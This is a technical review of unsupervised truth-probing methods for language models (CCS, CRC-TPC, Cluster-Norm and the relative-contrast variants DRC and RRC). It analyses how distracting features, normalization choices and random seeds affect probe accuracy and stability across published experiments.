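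For questions with two candidate answers, shuffling the order of the candidates helps only partly, by bringing qⱼ close to one half in clusters based on topic or wording. After reading both options, a model may also represent whether the first one is right, and it may do so in both completions. Clusters based on that feature would still have qⱼ near 1 or 0. This risk is greatest when the model represents the answer clearly, which is also when one would expect an unsupervised probe to work best.

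The clusters can split by sentiment only if there is a gap in the data between positive and negative reviews, though, and there may not be one. Many reviews are mixed, whereas each text contains either "Banana" or "Shed". Cluster-Norm improved accuracy on film reviews with random words, so the clusters in that experiment cannot have separated the reviews cleanly by sentiment.

If both the word and the sentiment did produce gaps, the pair averages would form four groups. Truth would survive if HDBSCAN returned the level of its hierarchy with two clusters, divided by word, but would be erased if it returned the level with four, divided by word and sentiment. By default, scikit-learn selects the most persistent clusters. An alternative setting always selects the smallest clusters, at the ends of the hierarchy, and would be more likely to erase truth.

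Microsoft's small model Phi-2 was an exception in the explicit-opinion experiment. Cluster-Norm probes did worse on it than probes trained with whole-dataset normalization. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable in general. Clusters with an uneven label balance could also produce this result. Because the film reviews have known labels, computing qⱼ for each cluster could test this explanation.

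Without labels, a researcher could compare the clusters with the model's zero-shot answers. If almost every question in one cluster gets "Yes" and almost every question in another gets "No", the clusters probably follow the answers, and normalizing them separately would do more harm than good. The zero-shot threshold needs the usual correction first, because a model that always favors "Yes" would make every cluster look unbalanced. Such a split is only a warning sign, since zero-shot answers may also follow a distracting feature.

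### When truth has a different direction in each cluster

Even perfect clusters leave one effect of the distracting feature in place. In the notation of the previous section, the pair difference after successful clustering is

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = s·t + s·uⱼ

where t is again the truth direction as a vector and uⱼ its combination with the word. The formula leaves out scaling. Both terms change sign with the right answer, so they average zero in a balanced cluster and centering doesn't change them. Laurito and colleagues keep these combinations deliberately, because they are related to knowledge.

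They can still mislead a probe. Let the combination be an exact XOR, so that uⱼ is u for "Banana" and −u for "Shed". Suppose t has length 1 and u is perpendicular to it, with length 1.2. On these two coordinates the pair differences are:

| Word | Positive completion true | Negative completion true |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | (1, 1.2) | (−1, −1.2) |
| Shed | (1, −1.2) | (−1, 1.2) |

The truth coordinate has a variance of 1 and the combination coordinate has a variance of 1.44, so CRC-TPC picks the combination. A probe along it classifies all the "Banana" pairs correctly and all the "Shed" pairs incorrectly, or the reverse, for an accuracy of 50%. If u had length 0.8, CRC-TPC would pick truth and classify every pair correctly. In the implicit-opinion experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the probes that reversed their predictions on companies showed the same kind of pattern.

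Training a separate probe in each cluster would avoid this conflict, because the truth direction is t + u throughout one cluster and t − u throughout the other. But the sign of each probe would be undetermined, so one would need to settle it separately for every cluster.

### Scaling and small clusters

A minimum size of five allows clusters too small for reliable statistics. In a cluster of five pairs, the two answers cannot each be right exactly half the time, and in one such cluster out of sixteen, the same answer will be right for all five pairs by chance. Even if cluster membership has nothing to do with the answers, truth keeps on average 1 − 1/n of its salience in clusters of n pairs, which is 80% for n = 5 and 98% for n = 50. Other features unrelated to the clusters lose the same proportion, so this loss alone should rarely change which feature has the highest variance.

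The standard deviations are a bigger problem. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed values is typically off by about a third, compared with a tenth for fifty values. If the true value is 1 and the estimates in two clusters are 0.67 and 1.33, scaling makes the same difference in truth twice as large in one cluster as in the other. The estimates for the positive and negative completions can also differ within a cluster, and then the question's content no longer cancels in the pair difference, as with whole-dataset scaling.

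Scaling within clusters can also amplify noise, even when the clusters are large. Suppose the word adds 3 or −3 to a coordinate, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over the whole dataset, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 3, so dividing by it reduces the noise to about 0.03. Within a cluster, the word is constant and the standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by it raises the noise to 1. If the noise is independent in the two completions, its variance in the pair difference is 2, about a thousand times the variance after whole-dataset scaling.

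A larger minimum cluster size makes the estimates more accurate, but scikit-learn treats smaller groups as noise, so a distracting feature that occurs in only a few pairs would not get its own cluster. It may be better to center within clusters and divide each coordinate by a single standard deviation, computed from all activations in the dataset. This would still remove the word in the example, where centering alone removed it, and would avoid both the noisy estimates and the amplified noise.

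## What the Cluster-Norm experiments found

Laurito and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm on their own versions of four experiments by Farquhar and colleagues: the random words, Alice's explicit opinion, her implicit opinion, and the differently worded instructions. With random words and with the explicit opinion, Cluster-Norm raised the average accuracy of CCS on their main model from near chance to 77%. It made no difference with the differently worded instructions, and the implicit opinion did not mislead the probes even without Cluster-Norm.

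### Setup and main results

Most of the results come from layer 24 of Mistral-7B. In preliminary runs, probes did best between 50% and 90% of the way through the model. Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and explicit-opinion experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model and from the last layer. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the other 30%, and summarized 50 probe fits in each experiment. They also trained a logistic regression with labels as a rough estimate of how well a linear probe could do.

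The table gives average accuracies in percent for Mistral-7B. The film-review rows cover the modified prompts, which contain the random word or Alice's opinion.

| Experiment | CCS, whole dataset | CCS, Cluster-Norm | CRC-TPC, whole dataset | CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| IMDB, explicit opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
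| CommonClaim, default | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

### Random words

Cluster-Norm worked best in the random-word experiment. After whole-dataset normalization, every CCS probe predicted the random word ("banana" or "shed") with high accuracy, but was near chance on the sentiment of the reviews. Cluster-Norm closed 59% of the gap between CCS and the labeled probe, and 70% of the gap for CRC-TPC. It helped because it changed the top principal component of the pair differences. In plots, this component separated the two words after whole-dataset normalization, but separated positive from negative reviews after Cluster-Norm.

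The remaining gap of 13 to 17 points may be there because some pairs ended up in the wrong cluster, or because the combination of truth and word, which Cluster-Norm leaves in place, misled some probes. Laurito and colleagues don't report how many clusters HDBSCAN found or how well those clusters matched the two words, so we can't tell which cause mattered more.

Averaged over all six models, the unsupervised methods did better with Cluster-Norm at each of the four layers, and they usually did better for individual models too. Cluster-Norm recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words, but the probes were still less accurate than Mistral-7B's direct answers about the reviews, which were right 86% of the time when the prompt contained no random word.

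### Alice's explicit opinion

CCS improved almost as much when the prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, but the reason is less clear. After whole-dataset normalization, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored about 50% on the true sentiment. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion, which they assigned at random, influenced only a few of the probes. Learning her opinion would explain a score near 50% for those few, but the others must have followed some third feature or no particular feature.

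Laurito and colleagues attribute the gain to removing Alice's opinion. That explanation fits the other models better, because her opinion often did distract their probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, the CRC-TPC results also count against it. If her opinion had been the most salient feature, CRC-TPC would have tracked it and scored about 50%, and removing it should have helped a lot. Instead, CRC-TPC started at 68% and gained one point.

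The scaling step may explain part of the improvement in CCS. One could test this by centering within each cluster but using a single scale for the whole dataset. If CCS still reached 77%, centering would be enough to explain the gain.

Averaged over the six models, CCS did better with Cluster-Norm at the lowest of the four layers, at the layer three quarters of the way up, and at the last layer. Laurito and colleagues do not claim an improvement at the middle layer. The gap between the two normalizations was smaller than with random words, and it tended to be smaller still on prompts that did not mention Alice's opinion.

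Phi-2 was the exception and did worse with Cluster-Norm. Laurito and colleagues' zero-shot results do not support their suggestion that Phi-2 is simply less capable. On the prompts with Alice's opinion, it answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 59% for Mistral-7B, 51% for Gemma-7B and 50% for Pythia-6.9B. If low capability were the problem, Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B should have been the outliers. Uneven label balance within the clusters is still a possible explanation.

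### Different instructions on CommonClaim

The default prompt asks whether a possible answer to a question is true or false. The literal and professor versions add instructions like those Farquhar and colleagues used for TruthfulQA, but only the professor version mentions Professor Smith. The correct response was "true" for half the data.

Both sets of instructions made the unsupervised probes more accurate, by 13 points for CRC-TPC and by 7 to 11 points for CCS. Cluster-Norm changed each average by at most one point. Laurito and colleagues conclude that Cluster-Norm does not make probes robust to changes in the prompt. In their view, the instructions changed the quality of the knowledge feature itself, and there was no distracting feature to remove.

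There may have been a distracting feature after all, one that Cluster-Norm missed. The labeled probe scored 81% with all three wordings, so truth was equally easy to find with labels. But CRC-TPC's top component tracked truth less well under the default wording, perhaps because another feature was mixed into it or ranked above truth. The plots support this a little, since true and false answers separated slightly more along the top component when the prompt included instructions. CRC-TPC's accuracy was also the same to the nearest point under both normalizations, as it would be if HDBSCAN had found no useful clusters.

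The truth direction can vary with a prompt's wording even when probes trained with labels are equally accurate for each wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that ask whether a statement is correct. In the early and middle layers the two directions had little in common, and for simple factual recall they were almost perpendicular. Normalization can't align directions that differ in this way. Probes trained on bare statements also did not transfer reliably to the other prompts, although they did better on arithmetic than on facts.

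The prompts affected the models' answers differently from the probes. Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy fell from 72% with the default prompt to 71% with the literal prompt and 65% with the professor prompt, even though its probes improved. Llama-3-8B was most accurate with the professor prompt, and Phi-2 with the literal prompt. Laurito and colleagues found this unexpected and did not explain it.

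The Cluster-Norm experiments used CommonClaim because the researchers considered many questions in TruthfulQA, the dataset in the original experiment, ambiguous. They also ran TruthfulQA for comparison. Probe accuracy on Mistral-7B varied so much in every setting that they drew no conclusion from it.

### The implicit opinion did not mislead the probes

Farquhar and colleagues had found that almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla adopted Alice's wrong answers about companies. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on any of three smaller models.

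On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate with either normalization, and a few scored near chance. A probe that gave Alice's answers would have scored near zero on the company questions, but none did. CRC-TPC got 100% of the company questions right with the misleading examples. Because whole-dataset normalization already worked, this experiment can't show whether Cluster-Norm is better.

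The models' own answers did change. With the misleading examples, zero-shot accuracy on company questions fell sharply:

| Model | Companies, normal examples | Companies, misleading examples | Other topics, normal examples | Other topics, misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Mistral-7B mostly gave the wrong answer about companies, but a direction in its activations separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and CRC-TPC found that direction without labels. Unsupervised probes are meant for cases like this.

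Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the different result. Mistral-7B has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, so it may not represent Alice's bias clearly enough for a probe to pick it up. The zero-shot results show that even the small models had learned something about her behavior from the examples, but not that this information was salient at layer 24, after the answer. The two models also differ in their training data and design. Repeating the experiment on several sizes of one model family would separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

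### A higher average is not a smaller spread

None of these gains shows that probes trained from different seeds agree more after Cluster-Norm. For example, neither CRC-TPC nor HDBSCAN has a random starting point, so on fixed data CRC-TPC would score 51% on every run with whole-dataset normalization and 81% on every run with Cluster-Norm. Its accuracy rose because the top principal component changed from tracking the random word to tracking the sentiment.

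Laurito and colleagues show the individual CCS fits in violin plots, which are wider where more fits have a similar accuracy. Their tables contain only averages, and they publish no standard deviations. In commenting on the plots, they describe a shift in accuracy but don't report that the spread narrowed. In the random-word experiment, all the probes were near chance to begin with, so their accuracies had little room to become more alike. On CommonClaim, the spread was slightly larger with the default prompt than with the other two, whichever normalization they used. On TruthfulQA, the spread was large throughout.

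The spread could even have grown in the random-word experiment. If all accuracies lie between a lower limit m and an upper limit M, and their average is μ, then

standard deviation ≤ √[(M − μ)(μ − m)]

If every probe scores between 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and 94%, the accuracy of the labeled probe, the standard deviation can be at most about 11 points when the average is 53%, but as high as about 21 points when the average is 77%. Fifty probes would average 77% if each scored 77%, but also if 31 scored 94% and 19 scored 50%. In the second case, a researcher who trained a single probe would have a 38% chance of getting one that is no better than guessing.

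The paper also does not specify whether all 50 fits used the same two random words, drawn from a large word list, and the same division into training and test data. If they did not, the violin plots combine variation between seeds with differences between datasets.

Schouten and Bloem report the averages and standard deviations across seeds that are missing here, but only for centering over the whole dataset. Across 30 seeds on Llama-2-7b, CCS averaged 87% on ordinary IMDB reviews, with a standard deviation of about zero at the answer token and 7 points at the full stop. A better normalization could therefore hardly reduce the variation at the answer token. SNLI and a dataset called ent_bank would be better tests, since their standard deviations were 14 and 10 points. If Cluster-Norm reduced those deviations without lowering the averages, that would be good evidence that it stabilizes CCS.

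The averages matter because of repeatable failures like CRC-TPC's on the city statements. Schouten and Bloem also found that CRC-TPC scored only 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on a dataset of comparisons when probing at the full stop, while the median CCS probe scored 93% and 92%, respectively.

### Planted and natural distractions

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that distracting features will rarely be as explicit in practice as a random word or a stated opinion. Each planted feature also took exactly two values and was unrelated to the right answer, and the random word split the data into equal halves. These convenient properties produce separate clusters in which both answers are about equally common.

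Many natural features, such as the length of a text or how pleasant an event is, vary by degree. HDBSCAN looks for gaps between groups, and these features may have none. Even if we force a split, much of the feature's variance remains. If a feature is spread evenly over a range and we cut the range in the middle, each half is half as wide, so the variance within it is a quarter of the original. In the earlier example, where the distracting combination had a variance of 9 and truth a variance of 1, this would leave 2.25, and CRC-TPC would still choose the distracting combination. Cutting the range into four equal parts would leave 0.56, which is less than truth's variance, but the clusters would be smaller and their statistics noisier.

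A dataset may also have several distracting features. Ten independent features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 pairs would have fewer than one pair per combination on average. Clustering can then separate only the few features that dominate the pair averages, and these may not be the ones that mislead the probe.

The experiments provide little direct evidence on natural distractions. The gains on film-review prompts without Alice's opinion are encouraging because those prompts contained no planted distraction, but scaling could also have contributed to the gains. There was no gain on CommonClaim, and the implicit-opinion experiment, which came closest to a realistic distraction, allowed no comparison. COPA would be a harder test, since Schouten and Bloem found that the most prominent direction there apparently tracked how pleasant the events were.

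### No independent replication found

Laurito and colleagues released their code, but a brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of Cluster-Norm and no study that used it. The evidence for the method therefore comes from one research group, and most of it is from tests on film reviews.

Later studies of CCS have kept to the standard method. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to 16 models to see whether probes treat a harmful statement and its safe counterpart as opposites. They wanted to evaluate the probes' consistency, not improve their accuracy. One of their measures, the Contradiction Index, is

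p(x⁺)·p(y⁺) + p(x⁻)·p(y⁻)

where x is the safe statement, y the harmful one, and the plus and minus signs stand for an appended "Yes" or "No". It is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements. If "Yes" gets a probability of 0.85 after one statement and 0.88 after the other, and "No" gets 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. Computing it for the same statements under both normalizations would show whether clustering makes a probe more consistent, although a probe that follows the wrong feature could be consistent as well.

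*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares a different unsupervised method with CCS, which it runs with the hyperparameters from the 2022 paper. Even at its best layer, CCS scored 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, while the new method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The uncertainties listed for CCS are at most 0.003, so its low scores were apparently not due to a few unlucky runs. It is unknown whether Cluster-Norm would have raised them.

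## Why CCS varies between random seeds

Schouten and Bloem provide the best measurements of how much CCS varies between seeds. They trained 30 CCS probes on each of nine datasets, changing only the random starting direction between runs. The activations came from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, either at the appended answer or at the full stop after it. They centered the activations and don't mention scaling, so the results show how stable CCS is with centering alone. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

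| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| copa | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| rte | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

Centering alone doesn't make CCS repeatable. All the datasets went through the same centering, yet some have almost no spread between seeds and others have a lot. The spread also depends on the position. SNLI varies less at the full stop than at the answer, while ent_bank varies more. A small spread can mean that every probe fails, as on COPA at the full stop.

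Some of these figures are doubtful because they don't match a second table in the same paper, which lists the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 seeds. For ent_bank at the answer token, the lowest accuracy is 84%, which is above the reported average of 79%. For IMDB at the full stop, all 30 accuracies lie between 87% and 89%, which rules out a standard deviation of 7 points. For SNLI at the answer token, the median is 86% and the average is 71%. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the average, so this 15-point gap is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 14 points, even allowing for rounding.

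The two tables may summarize different sets of runs. The paper does not explain the difference, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since November 2025. The main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful entries, because the second table also shows wide ranges for SNLI at the answer token (49% to 90%) and ent_bank at the full stop (48% to 94%).

### How the starting direction decides the result

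The seed can matter because the CCS loss can have several minima. Suppose the centered activations contain two features, truth and a rival, that both change sign between the members of a pair. Truth contributes 1 or −1, and the rival contributes r or −r. Neither feature predicts the other better than chance. The probe has weight θ₁ on truth, weight θ₂ on the rival and no offset.

If r = 1, a probe with θ = (2, 0) classifies every pair by truth, and one with θ = (0, 2) classifies every pair by the rival. Both have a loss of 0.014. Halfway between them, at θ = (1, 1), the two contributions cancel in half the pairs, so both texts in those pairs get a probability of 0.5 and the average loss rises to 0.132. Gradient descent reduces the loss at each step, so it can't cross from one solution to the other. The trained probe classifies by whichever feature contributes more to the scores at the start,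 which is truth if |θ₁| is larger than r|θ₂|.

For a random starting direction, the chance of ending at the rival is (2/π)·arctan(r). A probe that learns truth scores 100% in this example, and a probe that learns the rival scores 50%, which gives the following results:

| Strength of rival (r) | Probes that learn the rival | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 65% | 23 points |
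| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 30% | 85% | 23 points |
| 0.2 | 13% | 94% | 17 points |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

Weakening the rival from 2 to 0.5 raises average accuracy by 20 points but doesn't change the spread across seeds. The spread becomes small only when the rival is almost gone. A better normalization could therefore improve average accuracy a lot without making individual runs much more reliable.

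CCS probably varies less between seeds on real data than in this example. Real activations also contain noise, which smooths the barrier between the two solutions and gives the stronger feature a further advantage early in training. Without these effects, it would be hard to explain why all 30 probes agree so closely on Amazon and the city statements.

### Why consistency has to be relative

Schouten and Bloem examined what each part of the two-part loss contributes, to see whether the loss caused the instability. Probes trained on the consistency term alone averaged only 60% to 70% on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well. The obvious explanation is that these probes drift toward the degenerate solution, which gives every text a probability of 0.5.

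To test this, Schouten and Bloem blocked both ways the degenerate solution can arise. The probe's weights can shrink to zero, so they fixed the length of θ at one. The probe can also point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary, so they removed those directions. Even with both changes, consistency-only probes averaged between 58% and 74%. The confidence term must therefore do more than exclude the degenerate solution.

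Consistency is easy to achieve along any direction with little variation. For example, if a truth-like direction gives the two texts of a pair scores of 1.1 and −0.9, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.29. If a direction of pure noise gives them scores of 0.01 and 0.02, their probabilities are 0.502 and 0.505. The noise direction has a consistency loss about 30 times smaller, even though its two scores have the same sign.

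The confidence term counteracts this by rewarding large scores, which pulls the probe toward directions of high variance. That often helps, because people build contrast pairs to differ in one feature, and that difference is often among the largest sources of variation. But the pull is just as strong toward variation unrelated to the contrast. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the two scores should cancel *relative to their size*. In the example, the square of the scores' sum divided by the sum of their squares is 0.02 for the truth-like direction and 1.8 for the noise direction.

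*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* had already treated CCS as a trade-off between two vectors, the pair's midpoint and its displacement (the difference between its members). Its Midpoint-Displacement loss has a parameter that balances the two. One setting produced probes with nearly the same weights as CCS, and another gave tentative evidence of higher test accuracy. Schouten and Bloem use the same two vectors but correct for the overall variance along each direction.

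### Two probes without a random start

This correction leads to two methods that need no gradient descent. Let X and Y again be the scores of the positive and negative completions along a direction w. All scores average zero after centering. Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC) compares the variance of the pair differences with the variance of the individual scores by subtraction:

E(X − Y)² − [E(X²) + E(Y²)] = −2E(XY)

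DRC chooses the w of length one that makes this largest. One could instead look for the direction along which the sums X + Y vary least, but that leads to the same answer, because

E(X + Y)² − [E(X²) + E(Y²)] = 2E(XY)

If the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the centered activations, the solution is the top eigenvector of −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺). An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The other eigenvectors are the remaining directions in the ranked set mentioned earlier.

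Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) divides instead of subtracting:

E(X − Y)² / [E(X²) + E(Y²)]

The ratio is 2 if the two scores are always exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are always equal. An invented example shows how the two methods differ from CRC-TPC, which uses only the variance of the differences:

| Direction | E(X²) + E(Y²) | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
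| Truth | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic, mostly shared by the pair | 20 | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Large feature that partly contrasts | 18 | 24 | 6 | 1.33 |

If the data contain only truth and the topic, CRC-TPC picks the topic while DRC and RRC pick truth. If the data also contain the third feature, CRC-TPC and DRC both pick it, and only RRC still picks truth. But RRC ignores a feature's size, so a tiny fluctuation that happens to have opposite signs in every pair scores as well as truth.

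RRC is equivalent to whitening the activations and then applying an older method, CRC-TPC. Whitening all the centered activations together gives them the same variance in every direction, so E(X²) + E(Y²) becomes a constant. The direction with the highest ratio is then the direction with the highest variance of the differences, which is what CRC-TPC finds. Schouten and Bloem derive the whitening step but don't make this comparison.

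Their accuracies, in percent, thus include a direct test of what a normalization can do for a probe without a random start:

| Dataset and position | CCS lowest | CCS median | CCS highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| amazon, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
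| ent_bank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| snli, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| snli, full stop | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| copa, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| rte, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| rte, full stop | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

In the top three rows, whitening raised CRC-TPC from near chance to between 93% and 99%. The truth direction was already present before whitening, but other directions had more variance. It was the second principal component of the pair differences for the cities (97%) and Amazon (92%), and the fourth for the comparisons (94%). On SNLI at the answer token, however, whitening lowered the accuracy from 77% to 73%.

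Both new methods match CCS almost exactly where it is stable. When CCS varies between seeds, their accuracy falls between its best and worst runs, usually not near the best. On SNLI at the answer token, DRC's 82% is well above the 71% average reported for CCS but below the median CCS run. Someone who trains a single probe with DRC instead of CCS typically loses a few points of accuracy but avoids the risk of a run at 49%.

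EleutherAI's experiments on Quirky Models suggest the opposite. DRC uses only the part of the CRC-TPC formula that EleutherAI called consistency, and the best settings on that benchmark left this part out. The effects were small, and the benchmark tested transfer between contexts, so the conflict may be due more to the tests than to the formula.

Removing the random start also doesn't remove every source of instability. If two features have nearly equal eigenvalues, a slightly different sample of questions can reverse their order or mix them, and DRC then returns a different direction. Detecting this requires resampling the questions, not just rerunning DRC on the same ones, and Schouten and Bloem report no such test.

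### Eigenvalues as a warning sign

The eigenvalues help explain where CCS is unstable. If the pairs differ in exactly one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern on Amazon, where CCS results barely vary between seeds. On SNLI, the eigenvalues decline gradually, and no single direction dominates. The eigenvalues were flatter on the same datasets where CCS was less reliable, and Schouten and Bloem concluded that those datasets do not isolate one contrastive feature.

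COPA provides an example of a rival feature. Each prompt describes an event and asks which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect. The two completions end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Two eigenvalues stand out, so Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice in which the guests go hungry scored 3.2 and the choice in which the guests are gracious scored −2.3. For a smoke alarm going off, a burnt dinner scored high and a lit candle scored low. The unpleasant choice is wrong in the first example and right in the second, so the direction can't represent truth.

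The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. Ordinary principal component analysis gives almost the same result, with 54% accuracy for the first component and 71% for the second.

Something similar may happen on RTE. At the answer token, the second principal component of the pair differences scored 68%, while the median CCS probe scored 50% and the best scored 61%. The first component scored 49%, and nobody has identified what it represents. On SNLI, the first and third components each scored 77%, and some CCS probes reached 90%. Truth may be split across several components there, and the seed may determine how well a probe combines them.

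The evidence for the eigenvalue diagnosis is only suggestive. It rests on a visual comparison of nine datasets, and the published eigenvalues cover only the answer token, while the largest standard deviation (16 points, for ent_bank) occurs at the full stop. Datasets with flat eigenvalues also tend to be difficult, and the model may simply represent the answer less clearly on them. The interpretation of the first COPA direction comes from reading a few extreme examples, without sentiment labels to check it against.

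### Which causes normalization can reach

Normalization can reduce seed spread if it removes the rival feature, which in the earlier example means bringing r close to zero. Whole-dataset centering can't do this on COPA. The pleasant option is presumably choice 1 about as often as choice 2, so the rival feature's average effect is already close to zero, and subtracting it changes little.

Cluster-Norm could remove the rival feature, pleasantness, if its clusters grouped pairs by which option is pleasant. Both completions in a COPA pair contain both options, so the average of their activations may show whether choice 1 is the pleasant one. In a cluster where it always is, the rival feature has the same sign in every pair, and centering removes it. As noted earlier, though, HDBSCAN may find no gap in a feature that varies by degree, and if the clusters grouped pairs by the right answer, centering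 would remove truth instead.

Scaling activations changes the relative strength of features without removing them. This can lead a given seed to a different solution, and whether accuracy rises depends on which feature becomes relatively stronger. No available form of scaling distinguishes truth from another feature that separates the two statements in each contrast pair just as cleanly.

Normalization cannot fix other causes of variation between seeds. If the model barely represents the answer, removing competing features leaves only noise for the probe to fit. If the model represents truth along different directions for different kinds of question, several solutions remain even in perfectly clean data. Having too few training pairs can also make results vary.

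Suppose CCS is trained on 600 contrast pairs, with activations that have 4,096 coordinates. The pairs supply only 1,200 vectors, so a linear probe can give each pair almost any scores unless those vectors are linearly related beyond what centering imposes. For nearly every way of splitting the 600 questions into two groups, some linear probe reproduces the split with a training loss close to zero. Because these solutions have nearly the same loss, the starting direction and the optimizer determine which one training finds. The theorems by Farquhar and colleagues left open whether a linear probe could express such arbitrary solutions. It can on a small enough training set, though it will usually fail on new questions.

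*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports this kind of overfitting. On test data, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", or low probabilities to both. Accuracy stayed high because the probes usually gave the correct answer a higher probability. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularization than the 2022 paper used. Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, since one can always train on the questions one wants answered. Those questions are indeed available as training data, but training on them doesn't stop a probe from fitting an arbitrary split of them.

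### How similar are the directions?

Seeds can be compared by the directions of their probes as well as by accuracy. Roger trained ten CCS probes per dataset on UnifiedQA and GPT-J and measured the cosine similarity between their directions. He concluded that CCS finds roughly the same direction each time, at least on datasets where it is accurate. His standard was generous, since he considered a similarity of 0.4 already quite large. Two random directions in the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so 0.4 is far above chance, but probes that similar are still 66 degrees apart.

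Probes can point in different directions and still give the same answers. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in succession, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With all datasets combined, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA. Burns responded that he cared more about how many of these directions are functionally different, and that the 20 probes are equivalent for his purposes if they all sort the questions into the same two groups. Comparing the probes' answers question by question would show whether they do. It would also measure seed spread better than accuracy does, because two probes that are each right 80% of the time may agree on every question or disagree on up to 40% of them.

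### What an untrained probe already achieves

Training is not responsible for all of a CCS probe's accuracy, since the untrained random probes in Roger's experiments already averaged 75% on some easy datasets. A rough formula shows what such a baseline implies. Let v be truth's share of the total variance of the centered pair differences. If the rest is normally distributed and spread over many directions, and the researcher uses labels to choose the better sign, the expected accuracy of a random probe is

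½ + arcsin(√v)/π

If random probes average 75% accuracy, then v = 0.5, so truth would account for half of all the variation. An average of 60% would correspond to about 10% of the variation, and an average of 53% to about 1%.

The random-probe baseline is therefore relevant to stability. If truth dominates the pair differences, nearly every starting direction is already partly aligned with it, and the seeds should agree after training. If random probes score close to 50%, the starting direction carries little information about truth, and the probe is more likely to learn another feature. Measuring random-probe accuracy before and after a normalization would show whether the normalization had increased truth's share of the pair differences. This would take almost no compute, but it does require labels.

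### Restarts and optimizers

Researchers usually deal with variation between seeds by training several probes and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues did this with ten runs, so their published accuracies are weak evidence of how accurate a single run is.

In the two-feature example, ten random starts will nearly always produce at least one probe for each feature if r is between 0.5 and 2. With weights of equal length, the probe for the stronger feature has the lower loss. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss therefore selects the truth feature almost every time if r is 0.5 and the rival feature almost every time if r is 2. The spread between seeds nearly vanishes in both cases, but accuracy is 100% when r is 0.5 and 50% when r is 2. If the two features are equally strong, the choice between them stays random no matter how many probes one trains.

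With small training sets, the probe with the lowest training loss may even be the one that overfitted most. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes per dataset but don't report how loss correlated with accuracy across them. On SNLI, where accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, that correlation would show directly whether restarting and keeping the lowest-loss probe works.

CCS-Lib's version of CCS replaces Adam with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. Laurito and colleagues say this speeds up training but make no claim about variation between seeds. L-BFGS might help runs that would otherwise stop before they converge. But it still starts from a random direction, and if that direction leads to a rival feature, L-BFGS will converge to that feature faster.

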